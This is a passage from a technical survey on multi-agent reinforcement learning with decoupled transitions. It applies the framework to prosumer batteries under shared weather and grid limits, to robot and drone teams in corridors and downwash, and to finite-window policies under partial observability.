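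Feng and Liu, however, make a version of the same mistake when they calculate the bill. They argue that one household's bid is too small to move the price, so they treat bid and price as independent and multiply their expected values. But clouds raise everyone's demand at once, so even a bid too small to move the price can be high whenever the price is high. In this model the error distorts the predicted bill but not the best battery policy, because the battery does not affect the weather-dependent part of the bid. Feng and Liu also concede that the grid can absorb every surplus only while prosumers are a small part of the system.

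### Conditioning on the weather

The usual repair is the common state of Becker and colleagues, which here is a weather variable $w$ that every household observes and none affects. The transition law becomes

$$P(s',w'\mid s,w,a)=P_0(w'\mid w)\prod_{i=1}^n P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i,w).$$

If the households start independently and act only on the weather and their own batteries, their battery levels are independent given the whole weather history:

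$$\Pr(s_h=s)=\sum_{w_1,\dots,w_{h-1}}\Pr(w_1,\dots,w_{h-1})\prod_{i=1}^n d_{i,h}(s_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{h-1}).$$

Knowing only the current weather does not remove the correlation between the batteries. In the two-battery example, that correlation is 0.64 after one day. If the weather is independent from day to day, knowing the second day's weather gives no information about the first day's, so the correlation remains.

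The repair replaces one product with a sum of products, with one term for each weather history. With three kinds of weather and hourly steps, there are $3^{23}$, or about $9\times10^{10}$, possible histories before the last hour of a day. A household's exact best response may also depend on the history, because past weather helps to predict how full the other batteries are and hence the price.

Approximations can shorten the sum. Several sunny hours in a row fill every battery, however full it was before, so the sum may only need to cover the last few hours. If one label describes the weather for a whole day and all batteries start the day at known levels, the sum needs only three terms.

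Some results survive without any product formula. Brock, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinating Distributed Energy Resources with Nodal Pricing in Distribution Networks*, study prosumers who control batteries, electric cars or heat pumps. Each prosumer acts on the state of its own devices, its own demand and the public wholesale price. The random disturbances may be correlated, since hot weather, for example, can affect the wholesale price, household demand and indoor temperatures all at once. Brock and colleagues note that the standard conditions for a potential game fail for this reason, and also because the wholesale price belongs to no agent. They prove that the game still has a potential if three weaker conditions hold for every agent $i$:

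- At each step, one function records the change in agent $i$'s reward whenever its own state and action change.
- The other agents' policies do not depend on agent $i$'s local state.
- The probabilities of everything outside agent $i$'s local state, including the other agents' next states, do not depend on agent $i$'s state or action.

The proof follows the earlier argument for decoupled transitions, which assumes that agent $i$ does not influence anything outside its local state, but not that everything outside is independent of that state.

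The household game is therefore still a potential game under common weather, and methods that increase the potential still apply. But common weather invalidates any calculation that averages over the other households by multiplying their separate probabilities.

Brock and colleagues computed such an equilibrium for a standard 18-node test network with 15 batteries. The disturbances to prices and demand had a correlation coefficient of 0.9. Each battery's level changed by exactly the amount its owner chose, so the disturbances did not affect the batteries directly. The disturbances could still make them move together, because all the owners respond to the same wholesale price.

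### Limits that change the price and limits that change the battery

The local wires are a different problem because they can let one household influence another's battery. Suppose two households share a transformer that can pass 6 kWh per hour to the grid, and each wants to export 4 kWh in the same hour. Their total is 2 kWh over the limit, or 1 kWh per household. Whether the transitions stay decoupled depends on what happens to the 1 kWh that each household cannot export.

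| What happens to household 1's excess 1 kWh | Effect on its battery | Where the limit belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer tolerates a brief overload, and the household pays a charge | None | Reward |
| The solar inverter reduces the panels' output, and the energy is lost | None | Reward |
| The home controller sends it from the panels to the battery | The battery gains 1 kWh | Transition |
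| It was to come from the battery, and now stays there | The battery keeps 1 kWh | Transition |

This is the difference between a transmitter that discards a failed packet and one that keeps it. In the last two cases, household 1's battery level depends on whether household 2 exports at the same time, even when household 1 acts the same way. The same happens in the evening if a safety device divides a transformer's capacity among the electric cars charging from it, because each car gets less power when more are plugged in.

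If nothing else is random, the dependence level in these cases is 1, its maximum, even though the battery level shifts by only 1 kWh. This is because total variation distance measures how distinguishable two distributions are, regardless of how far apart their values lie. Whether the coupling matters therefore also depends on how often the limit binds and how much energy it holds back.

A fixed export cap of 3 kWh per household would decouple the batteries again but waste capacity, as fixed shares of time slots do on a radio channel. A household exporting alone would have to hold back 1 kWh that the transformer could carry.

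Published models usually include the network limit in the price. Brock and colleagues charge each household the marginal cost of serving it, including the cost of power losses and deviations from normal voltage. In their simplified network equations, the voltage at one house is a linear function of the loads at all houses. One household's consumption therefore changes another's price but not the dynamics of its battery. The operator can raise the weight on voltage deviations in the price until voltages stay within an acceptable range.

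In the test network, these prices improved a combined measure of energy costs and voltage by at least 8% over charging everyone the wholesale price, and did almost as well as policies trained to cooperate. Voltages still strayed from normal by as much as 10% in a four-day simulation. If real inverters cut their output at such voltages, the voltage limit, which the model treats as a price, would also change what the batteries do. The model leaves out line capacity limits, which operators usually handle by rerouting power.

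Feng and Liu include line limits only on the high-voltage transmission network. The system operator accepts every household's bid and chooses which power plants run, and the price at each location includes the cost of congestion. This works because large power plants can adjust their output. A street transformer may have no plant behind it, in which case the panels, cars and batteries have to adjust instead.

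*A Consensus Based Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Liu's slides on trading between neighbours, describes such trades as purely financial and proposes artificial penalties during training for agents that violate network limits. These penalties may teach agents to avoid overloads, but they do not determine what the equipment does when an overload occurs.

Limits on averages leave a similar gap. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) simulates an energy marketplace in which sellers learn an equilibrium that respects a bound on the average energy provided. Such a bound suits a monthly quota but does not protect a transformer, because exports that alternate between 0 and 12 kWh per hour satisfy an average limit of 6 while still reaching 12.

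Households scattered across a large market rarely share a transformer, but they may face the same wholesale price. The household game therefore describes them best, provided that their weather correlations are small enough for the number of households. It fits neighbours trading on one street less well because they share both weather and wires.

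## Robot teams: separate motion, joint tasks and physical contact

The decoupled model suits robots that work far apart, because a distant teammate's actions don't affect how a robot moves. The model can fail when robots share a corridor, a doorway or airspace, because one robot can block another's path.

### Rovers and shared sites

In Becker and colleagues' main example, three rovers explore adjacent regions that contain seven sites. Three of the sites lie on borders, and two rovers can reach each of these. A rover's local state consists of its location, the time left in the day and a record of the sites it has sampled. It can drive to another site or collect data where it is, and both take time. No other rover can change its local state.

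The reward depends on the other rovers. Each rover earns a site's value for collecting there, and the team receives a correction if both do.

| Shared site | Value to one rover | Total if both collect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 15 | +5 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | −4 |

The rovers move independently, so the expected correction is the correction multiplied by each rover's own probability of collecting. Rover 1 can therefore plan alone once it has adjusted the values of its shared sites. If rover 3 collects at site 4 with probability $q$, a visit by rover 1 adds $9-9q$ to the team's total. Site 1, which only rover 1 can reach, adds 6. If rover 1 has time for only one of these sites, it should choose site 1 whenever $q$ is above 1/3.

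The robots' motion is independent partly because of how the model describes space. Becker and colleagues assume that several rovers can collect at one site at the same time without interfering with each other. In their other example, unmanned aircraft scout a combat zone, and each grid square represents a mile of airspace, so many aircraft fit in one square. They point out that NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on opposite sides of Mars, so "overlapping" sites could be similar rock formations.

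The model also assumes that one rover's work cannot change how long another's takes. It can change the value of the other's work, even in a way that depends on which rover finishes first. If a map from rover 1 let rover 2 finish sooner, rover 2's remaining time would depend on rover 1, and the transitions would be coupled.

### Coverage and surveillance

Camera drones that watch an area have a similar structure. In *Learning Closed-Loop Parametric Nash Equilibria of Multi-Agent Collaborative Field Coverage* (2025), each drone moves according to its own transition law and earns a reward for the targets its downward camera covers, minus any overlap with the other drones' views. A later section discusses how to design such rewards.

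The drones' camera views overlap long before the drones would collide. A camera that sees 30 degrees to each side from a height of 10 metres covers 5.8 metres in each direction, so two such views overlap once the drones are within 11.5 metres of each other. Drones half a metre wide collide only when their centres are half a metre apart. So drones that spread out to avoid overlap usually avoid collisions too.

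The paper assumes that a low-level controller handles any remaining collision risk. That controller must change a drone's path when another drone is near, so the transitions are not strictly independent, but this matters little if the drones rarely meet. Sharing discoveries in flight also couples the drones, as in the house search of Oliehoek and colleagues, where both robots observe the "target found" flag.

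Etesami lists robotic navigation and coverage among the natural applications of independent chains. Independence is harder to justify for navigation because robots with different destinations often have to cross paths.

### Three models of a one-lane corridor

Many papers on robot navigation put collisions in the reward. The survey *Where Paths Collide* (2025) lists a collision penalty among the common reward components. It also describes treating collisions as hard constraints, under which an action that would cause an immediate collision may be invalid. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) combines the product formula with a large penalty for robots that come within a body's width of each other. *Distributed scalable coupled policy algorithm for networked multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) simulates ten robots travelling along a network of one-way paths.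 Each robot receives a penalty for every neighbour on the same path, but the penalty does not slow it down.

Consider a corridor with three cells, A, B and C, between a left room and a right room. Each cell has space for one robot, and the rooms have space for both. Robot 1 is in A and heading right, robot 2 is in C and heading left, and both try to enter B. Each robot's wheels slip with probability 0.1, in which case it stays where it is. There are at least three ways to model what happens next:

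- **Penalty:** both robots may enter B, and each pays a penalty if they share it.
- **Blocking:** a robot can enter a cell only if the cell was empty at the start of the step. If both reach for the same empty cell, a coin toss decides who gets it.
- **Crash:** both may enter B, but if they do, they are wrecked and the run ends.

| Next positions (robot 1, robot 2) | Penalty | Blocking | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
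| B, B | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81, and the run ends |
| B, C | 0.09 | 0.495 | 0.09 |
| A, B | 0.09 | 0.495 | 0.09 |
| A, C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The penalty column is the product of two individual laws, since each robot enters B with probability 0.9 whatever the other does. The blocking column is not a product, because each robot enters B with probability 0.495, which would put both there with probability 0.245 if they moved independently, but the actual probability is 0. The dependence level under blocking is at least 0.9, since robot 1 enters B with probability 0.9 if robot 2 stays in C and with probability 0 if robot 2 is already in B.

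The crash model produces the same positions as the penalty model in this step, but it violates the product formula one step later. A robot in B that tries to move to C normally succeeds with probability 0.9, but it never succeeds if it has just hit the other robot. Letting the robots keep driving and cancelling their later rewards would not fix this, because the reward would then depend on whether a crash had already happened, and the state would need a "crashed" flag that both robots can change.

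### A plan that works only in the penalty model

Now suppose that the wheels never slip, the robots start in opposite rooms, and each must reach the other's starting room. Each robot receives a penalty of 1 per step until it arrives, and a further penalty of 1 when the two share a cell. The table gives the pair's total penalty under three plans, with and without an extra penalty of 1 per robot for swapping places.

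| Plan | Penalty for sharing a cell | Penalty for sharing or swapping | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both set off at once | 10 | 10 | Never arrive |
| Robot 2 waits 1 step | 9 | 11 | Never arrive |
| Robot 2 waits 4 steps | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the reward penalises only sharing a cell, the highest-reward plan is for robot 2 to wait one step. The robots then reach neighbouring cells, B and C, and pass through each other by swapping cells. If swapping is also penalised, the highest-reward plan is for both to set off at once and take the penalty for meeting in B. In the blocking model, either plan leaves the robots stuck face to face in the corridor. They avoid this only if robot 2 waits until robot 1 has left the corridor.

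Researchers who plan routes for many robots call this a corridor conflict. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (2021) shows why it is difficult for a planner that forbids one collision at a time. Each robot can avoid the forbidden collision by waiting once, but its new path still conflicts with the other robot's. In the paper's example, only two of the search's sixteen final branches contain an optimal solution.

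A larger penalty solves the problem in the three-cell corridor, but the same penalty may fail in a longer one. With three cells, taking turns adds 4 steps and meeting incurs the penalty $c$ twice, so the robots take turns if $c$ is above 2. With $k$ cells, taking turns adds $k+1$ steps, so $c$ must exceed $(k+1)/2$, which is 10.5 for 20 cells.

Some published penalties are small by this standard. *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence*, another path-planning study, from 2025, penalizes each robot 0.5 per step and adds $0.5\,p/N$ if $p$ of the $N$ robots take the same path segment. Sharing a segment therefore adds a smaller penalty than waiting one step, unless all the robots share it.

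The crash model needs a crash penalty too, because a crash ends the travel penalties. If both robots set off at once, they crash after two steps with a total travel penalty of 4, compared with 12 for taking turns. A learning algorithm would therefore favour crashing unless the crash penalty were more than 4 per robot.

In Spaan and Melo's experiments on larger maps, two robots each earned 10 for reaching a goal and lost 100 whenever they were too close together near a door. The robots could coordinate only in cells around the doors, and by then some had no other route to the goal. Spaan and Melo report that these robots "choose to go" through and accept the penalty. On one map, the average score was −0.70. Letting the robots coordinate one cell earlier raised it to 10.57, almost equal to the 10.60 of a central controller. At a real doorway, the robots that coordinated later might have blocked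 each other and not got through at all.

### When a penalty is good enough

A penalty is an adequate substitute for a collision if the policies rarely cause contact. To see why, run the penalty model and a realistic model with the same policies and the same random slips. As long as the robots never make contact, they do exactly the same in both. The two models can differ only in runs with contact, so

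$$|V_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{penalty}}|\le p\,D.$$

Here $V$ is the team's expected reward without the penalties, $p$ is the probability that the robots ever make contact, and $D$ is the most that contact can change the total reward. The penalty model itself provides an upper limit on $p$, namely the expected number of contacts. If sharing a cell is the only kind of contact, this is

$$p\le\sum_{h}\sum_{x}d_{1,h}(x)\,d_{2,h}(x),$$

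where $d_{i,h}(x)$ is the probability that robot $i$ is in cell $x$ at step $h$. The calculation is valid only if "contact" includes everything that would stop or divert a real robot, such as a swap or driving too close behind another robot. If each contact costs the team at least $D$, the score of a plan in the penalty model, penalties included, is never higher than what it would earn in reality.

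Suppose again that the wheels in the corridor example slip with probability 0.1. Robot 1 is still in the corridor in 34% of runs if robot 2 waits 4 steps, 1.6% if it waits 6, and 0.04% if it waits 8. In a run of 50 steps, a jam reduces the pair's total reward by at most 100, and each extra step of waiting reduces it by 1. The penalty model's estimate of the expected reward is therefore off by at most 1.6 for the 6-step plan and 0.04 for the 8-step plan.

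An experiment with humanoid robots gives an example of such a margin. In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, Labiosa and Hanna (2025) trained pairs of NAO robots to play simple football in a simulator that did not model collisions between robots. They then ran the policies on real robots without further training. Each task had ten trials from each of three starting positions.

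| Task and starting position | Success, robots trained at about four times real size | Success, robots trained at real size |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field, 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Empty field, 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Empty field, 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Stationary defender, 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stationary defender, 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stationary defender, 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Labiosa and Hanna suggest that the robots learned to keep their distance because of the oversized bodies. The larger size also changed the distance between the robot's centre and the point where it touched the ball, so the margin may not explain the whole gain. With ten trials each, only the larger differences are reliable. The experiment supports leaving out collisions between two robots on an open field, but it does not support decoupled transitions as a whole, because both robots move the same ball and the simulator includes this.

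In *Scalable Task-Driven Robotic Swarm Control via Collision Avoidance and Learning Mean-Field Control*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach with drones. In their model, each drone's next position is its current position plus its chosen movement and some noise, and the reward depends on how the whole swarm is distributed. The researchers learned a policy in this model and added collision avoidance afterwards. Ten small Crazyflie drones, each choosing its target based on its own position and the time, then followed a moving formation without colliding. In simulation, strong collision avoidance reduced performance when there were many drones.

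They also prove that the policy stays nearly optimal if the drones are numerous and small enough. The proof assumes that collision avoidance shifts each drone by at most $4Nr$, where $N$ is the number of drones and $r$ is their radius. For ten drones with a radius of 5 cm, that limit is 2 metres, half the width of the simulated square. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about a real swarm of this size, and the flight test is better evidence.

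### Safety layers and crowds

Adding a collision-avoidance layer to a policy brings the penalty model close to the blocking model. *JaxRobotarium* (2025), a simulator connected to a public robot test bed, includes such a layer because real deployments often require one. Its layer solves a small optimisation problem to keep the robots apart, so each robot's movement depends on the others' positions as well as its own command.

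*Safe Decentralized Density Control of Multi-Robot Systems using PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2025) tested four quadcopters in a 3 × 3 metre cage. They had to gather around a target while staying out of a forbidden area. The two with a clear path flew straight towards the target until collision avoidance stopped them. The other two then could not get past, and the team's error stopped falling. A model with independent motion would have predicted that all four kept going.

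Crowding can make contact much more common. *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026) simulates robots in a confined arena, where doubling the swarm from 50 to 100 multiplied contacts by 87. If the robots moved independently and each visited the same places as before, contacts would rise only about fourfold, in proportion to the number of pairs. Someone who tested the penalty model with 50 robots would therefore badly underestimate contacts among 100.

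Crowding can also affect coverage tasks. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), the rate of collisions between robots reached 34.57% for one controller. In confined spaces, each additional robot added less new coverage because the robots met more often. Someone using a model with separate motion would attribute the whole loss to overlapping views and might recommend spreading the robots out where there is no room.

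### Airflow and shared loads

Drones can disturb one another without touching, because a hovering quadrotor pushes air downwards and this downwash reduces the lift of any drone below it. In *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems*, Kiran, Ayanian and Breuer (2025) mounted two Crazyflies on force sensors and ran all the motors at a constant voltage, enough for each drone to hover. They varied the distance between the drones and recorded the forces three times at each position, for 30 seconds each time. The lower drone's position and motor command stayed the same throughout, so any change in its thrust came from the other drone.

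With the upper drone 13 cm directly above, the lower drone's thrust fell to 65% of its hover value, while the upper drone kept 90%. A drone with 65% of its hover thrust would drop about 7 cm in 0.2 seconds without correction. The effect on thrust had almost disappeared when the drones were 62 cm apart vertically or 10 cm apart sideways. The tilting force on the lower drone was greatest when the upper one was about 6.5 cm to the side. The speed of approach also affected thrust. At the same distance, the lower drone had less thrust while the upper one was approaching than while it was moving away.

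A penalty can still work here if it covers the whole region of disturbed air. An earlier experiment that Kiran and colleagues describe kept Crazyflies 60 cm apart vertically and 24 cm horizontally. That spacing makes their motion nearly independent but takes up a lot of space. Drones that must fly closer together need a model of the airflow. *Online Adaptation for Flying Quadrotors in Tight Formations* (2025) models the force on each drone as the sum of the effects of all the drones above it, so the bottom drone in a stack of three depends on both others.

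Racing drones can disturb one another's airflow and collide at narrow gates. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) compared policies trained alone on the track with policies trained against varied opponents. In simulated races between four copies of the same policy, drones trained alone collided at the first gate with 85% probability because they all chose the same racing line. Averaged over races with one to eight drones, the crash rate was 77.99% for drones trained alone and 23.30% for drones trained against opponents.

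This comparison shows that separately planned motion can fail badly in a narrow passage, but it does not isolate the effect of the transition model, because the drones trained alone could not see their opponents and had no penalty for approaching them. Geles and colleagues started training with opponents that were invisible and could not collide, and only later introduced physical interaction. Their final simulator includes downwash, and most collisions in it end the run. The penalty for flying near an opponent applies only within 20 cm, so beyond that distance the drones have to learn about disturbed air from its effect on their flight.

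In real races between four of these drones, each completed 90.87% of the course on average. But small drones in *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recovered from some mid-air collisions and flew on. For this reason, Geles and colleagues let the simulated run continue after 10% of collisions between drones. A collision that both drones survive still changes their motion, so the transitions remain coupled.

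A penalty that keeps robots apart cannot help when they must carry an object together. If two robots hold opposite ends of a beam, each robot's next position depends on the other's movement at every step, as it does for Goldman and Zilberstein's rovers when they push the same obstacle. Decoupled transitions can be restored by merging the two robots into one agent whose local state includes the beam's position, as with two users whose packets collide.

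## Adding partial sensing

The results so far mostly assume that each agent knows its own local state. In practice, agents often have only rough information about it. For example, a robot estimates its position from noisy sensors, and a user's count of waiting packets may be out of date. Most of the earlier structure still holds if the agents' observations are independent, although agents now need memory. Much less of it holds when the observations are dependent.

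### Three gaps in information

An agent may be unable to observe the other agents. Local policies already work without such observations, and the agent can still plan its best response without loss, because the others affect its planning problem only through averages.

An agent that sees its own state inexactly needs its past readings and actions as well as its current reading. In the transmission game of Jordan and Kamgarpour, a user's reading of its queue is correct 55% of the time. If a user reads "full" at the first two steps, its queue is full at the second step with probability 0.62 if it waited in between, but only 0.20 if it transmitted. Goldman and Zilberstein conjecture that optimal policies in such problems depend on the entire sequence of observations. They leave open whether independence makes planning easier than in the general case.

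Finally, an agent's sensor may respond to the other agents. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of a site with room for only one robot. A robot that finds itself there knows the other is elsewhere without having seen it or received a message.

### When the joint belief is a product

A belief is a probability distribution over hidden states, given what someone has observed. Let $\tau_i$ be agent $i$'s own history of readings and actions. If starting states, transitions and observations are independent and policies are local, the belief of an observer who knows all the histories is

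$$b_h(s\mid\tau)=\prod_{i=1}^n b_{i,h}(s_i\mid\tau_i).$$

The proof follows the same pattern as the one for the joint distribution of states. After action $a_i$ and reading $o_i$, agent $i$ updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{i,h+1}(s_i')\;\propto\;O_i(o_i\mid s_i')\sum_{s_i}P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\,b_{i,h}(s_i),$$

where $O_i(o_i\mid s_i')$ is the probability of the reading in state $s_i'$. The joint update multiplies the agents' sensor probabilities and transition probabilities. Each factor belongs to one agent, so a product at step $h$ gives a product at step $h+1$.

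User 2's records therefore cannot improve user 1's estimate of queue 1, and user 1 learns nothing about queue 2 from its own readings. With the others' policies fixed, user 1 faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent sees only through noisy readings. The other users affect user 1's problem only through the averaged reward.

The joint belief can stop being a product of local beliefs when one reading depends on several local states. Suppose two queues are independently full with probability 1/2 each, and a shared warning lamp lights up if at least one is full. Once the lamp is lit, three joint states remain, each with probability 1/3. Each queue is then full with probability 2/3. Multiplying these gives 4/9 for both being full, but the true probability is 1/3.

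Seeing the other agents' actions disrupts the product form of beliefs less. In *Decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning with shared actions* (2020), everyone observes all past actions, and the belief anyone can form from those actions is still a product because user 2's action is evidence about queue 2 alone. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (2023) proves a related result for two agents who share some of their information. However, policies that respond to observed actions are no longer local, so the earlier argument for a potential game fails even though the beliefs are still products.

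### Acting on the last few readings

A user with two possible readings and two actions has $2\cdot4^{h-1}$ possible histories at step $h$, which is 2,048 at step 6 and about $10^{60}$ at step 100. Jordan and Kamgarpour therefore study policies that use only a window of the last $m$ readings and the $m-1$ actions between them.

A short window works only if older information loses its value. The formal condition, filter stability, requires a number $\rho>0$ such that for any two histories $\tau$ and $\tau'$, any action $a$ and any reading $o$,

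$$\|b(\cdot\mid\tau,a,o)-b(\cdot\mid\tau',a,o)\|_{TV}\le(1-\rho)\,\|b(\cdot\mid\tau)-b(\cdot\mid\tau')\|_{TV}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. If two agents with different beliefs take the same action and get the same reading, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by at least the fraction $\rho$. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) traces this property to readings that are too noisy to outweigh everything else, or to states that mix quickly.

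In the transmission game, waiting multiplies the distance between two beliefs by 0.94 − 0.125 = 0.815, and transmitting multiplies it by 0.075. A reading can then increase the distance by a factor of at most 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22. Jordan and Kamgarpour report a largest combined factor of 0.996, the product of 0.815 and 1.22, and hence $\rho\approx0.004$. This is slightly too pessimistic, because in their definition the queue changes before the reading arrives, and after any change a user is at most 94% sure that its queue is full. The largest factor is then 0.970, which gives $\rho\approx0.03$.

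Both figures describe the worst single step, and typical beliefs converge much faster. Suppose one user is certain that its queue is full and another is certain that its queue is empty, so the distance is 1. After both wait five times, the distance is 0.28 if every reading is "full" and 0.38 if every reading is "empty". After both transmit once, it is below 0.09.

Several papers offer shortcuts for checking the condition. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) uses the Dobrushin coefficient, which is the smallest overlap between any two rows of a probability table. For a waiting user the rows are (0.875, 0.125) and (0.06, 0.94), so the coefficient is 0.06 + 0.125 = 0.185. Jordan and Kamgarpour use the same name for one minus this overlap, which here is 0.815.

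*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) subtracts the transition and sensor coefficients from 1, multiplies the results, and infers filter stability if the product is below 1. In that form the test is too easy to pass. For a queue that never changes, watched by the 55% sensor, the coefficients are 0 and 0.9, so the product is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Yet a user who is certain that the queue is full and one who is certain that it is empty will never agree, whatever readings they get. Calculating the contraction directly, as above, is safer.

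Very accurate sensors cause a different difficulty, because a single reading can greatly widen a small difference. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives an example with three hidden states and two readings, where the sensor errs with probability $\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$, the bounds based on Dobrushin coefficients no longer apply, but a different measure of distance still gives a contraction factor of $(3-\epsilon)/(3+\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ the factor is 0.993, so halving the error bound takes about 100 more steps of memory.

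### The error from a short window

If two histories end in the same window, the beliefs they produce at the start of the window differ by at most 1. Each of the window's $m-1$ pairs of an action and a reading then multiplies the distance by at most $1-\rho$, so the beliefs at the end differ by at most $(1-\rho)^{m-1}$.

Jordan and Kamgarpour use this to replace the original game with a "superstate" game whose states are the players' windows. Each player's belief in a window comes from applying Bayes' rule along it, starting from the initial distribution. At each step, the wrong belief changes the expected reward by at most $2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$. It also changes the probabilities of the next reading, which affects later rewards by at most $2H(1-\rho)^{m-1}$. Together these are at most $4H(1-\rho)^{m-1}$ per step, so over $H$ steps a player's value in the two games differs by at most

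$$\epsilon_\rho^m=4H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}.$$

An $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium of the superstate game is an $(\epsilon+2\epsilon_\rho^m)$-approximate equilibrium of the original, even when players can deviate to policies that use their whole history. The factor of 2 arises because the error affects both the value of the current policy and the value of the best deviation.

The original game has an exact potential under window policies, by the same argument as with visible states. The superstate game has this potential only approximately. When one player changes its policy, its gain and the change in the potential differ by at most $2\epsilon_\rho^m$. Jordan and Kamgarpour call such a game near-potential. An algorithm that ascends the potential still makes progress until the remaining gains are comparable to this error.

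A limit on average costs adds a further error. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) shows for a single agent that a short window distorts both how much reward policies earn and which policies meet the limit. A mobile knows how much power it has used. But if it must also keep its average queue short, and sees the queue only roughly, a policy that appears to meet the limit may violate it. Under filter stability, both errors shrink geometrically as the window grows.

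### Learning an equilibrium without communication

The algorithm runs in rounds. In each round, every player does the following:

1. It plays $T$ episodes with a fixed window policy, replacing its action with a random one with probability $\zeta$.
2. It counts how often each window and action lead to each next window, and averages the rewards it received for each window and action.
3. It works backwards from the last step to estimate the value of each action in each window.
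4. It shifts its policy part of the way towards the action with the highest estimated value.

This is soft policy iteration with windows in place of visible local states. No player sees another's readings, actions, rewards or policy, but all players must agree in advance to run the same algorithm at the same time.

The convergence theorem assumes a finite game with rewards between 0 and 1, in which starting states, transitions and observations are independent and policies are local. It also needs four further assumptions:

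- **Step-by-step potential.** The rewards have a potential at each step, as defined earlier.
- **Filter stability.** The inequality above holds for some $\rho>0$.
- **Noisy sensors.** Every reading has probability at least $\beta>0$ in every state. Players can ensure this by adding a little random noise to their own readings, at the cost of some information.
- **Coverage.** The policies that occur during learning visit the windows that a best response would visit. A number $\kappa$ measures by how much they may fall short.

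The coverage assumption is the hardest to check because it concerns the path the algorithm will take. Jordan and Kamgarpour list it as a limitation and leave open which games have a small $\kappa$.

Under these assumptions, with probability $1-\delta$, at least one of the $K$ policies produced is an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not identify which one, and players who cannot communicate have no obvious way to determine this together.

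If each player has at most $A$ actions and $O$ readings, the total number of samples and computations is at most of order

$$\Big(\frac{\kappa NHAO}{\beta\epsilon}\Big)^{C\rho^{-1}\log(A/(\beta\epsilon))}\log(1/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of players and $C$ is a constant. The bound is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. The number of players appears in the base and not in the exponent. Each player keeps statistics only on its own windows, of which there are 2,048 at step 6 of the transmission game. A method that tracked the joint window of ten users would face $2048^{10}$, or about $10^{33}$.

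The exponent also contains $1/\rho$, which is about 250 if $\rho=0.004$. This does not matter in a short game, because a window never needs to be longer than the game. But the theorem's sample size is still more than $10^{28}$ episodes per round in the six-step transmission game with full-length windows and $\epsilon=0.1$.

### Two experiments

Jordan and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm in two simulations that needed far less data than that.

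| | Transmission game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Players and steps | 2 users, 6 steps | 2 robots, 10 steps |
| Probability of a correct reading | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Window lengths | 1 to 6 | 1 to 3 |
| Rounds | 500 | 100 |
| Episodes per round | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Independent runs | 8 | 8 |
| What they measured | Exact gain from the best deviation | Expected total reward of both robots |
| Filter stability | Holds, $\rho\approx0.004$ | Fails |

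The transmission game's state space is small enough to calculate the equilibrium gap exactly. This gap is the most that either user could gain by deviating to any policy based on its full history. For every window length, the gap fell by one to two orders of magnitude within about 20 rounds and then levelled off. It levelled off at a lower value for longer windows, except that the curves for $m=5$ and $m=6$ coincided. Jordan and Kamgarpour attribute this to five pairs of actions and readings already covering a user's whole history.

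The error term cannot explain these results. For $m=6$ and $\rho=0.004$ it is $4\cdot36\cdot0.996^5\approx141$, while no user's total reward can exceed 6. With the sharper value $\rho=0.03$ it is still about 124. The bound on the equilibrium gap is twice as large, so it would fall below 6 only if $\rho$ were above 0.54. A window of six covers the entire game, so its true approximation error is zero. The gap remaining at that length must come from the learning, for example from sampling noise and random exploration.

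The experiment is nevertheless good evidence that short windows work in this game, because it measures the equilibrium gap directly and allows deviations with full memory. Short windows probably work here because beliefs converge quickly, as calculated above, which the worst-case $\rho$ does not reflect. The floor declines, as the theory predicts, but the experiment does not test the predicted rate.

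The gridworld has nine cells, two of them walls. Two robots start in the top-left and bottom-left corners and head for the same goal, and the only way between the two halves of the grid is through the centre cell. Each robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it arrives, or −5 if it shares a cell with the other, and a reward of 10 on arrival. Robots may share a cell, so their motion is decoupled in the same way as in the corridor model with penalties. With probability 0.1, a random action replaces the one the robot chose.

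| Window length | Expected total reward of both robots |
|---|---|
| 1 | about −19 |
| 2 | 5.15 |
| 3 | 5.32 |

Two robots that never arrived and never met would score −20, so a single reading is nearly useless. Remembering one reading and action gives most of the improvement.

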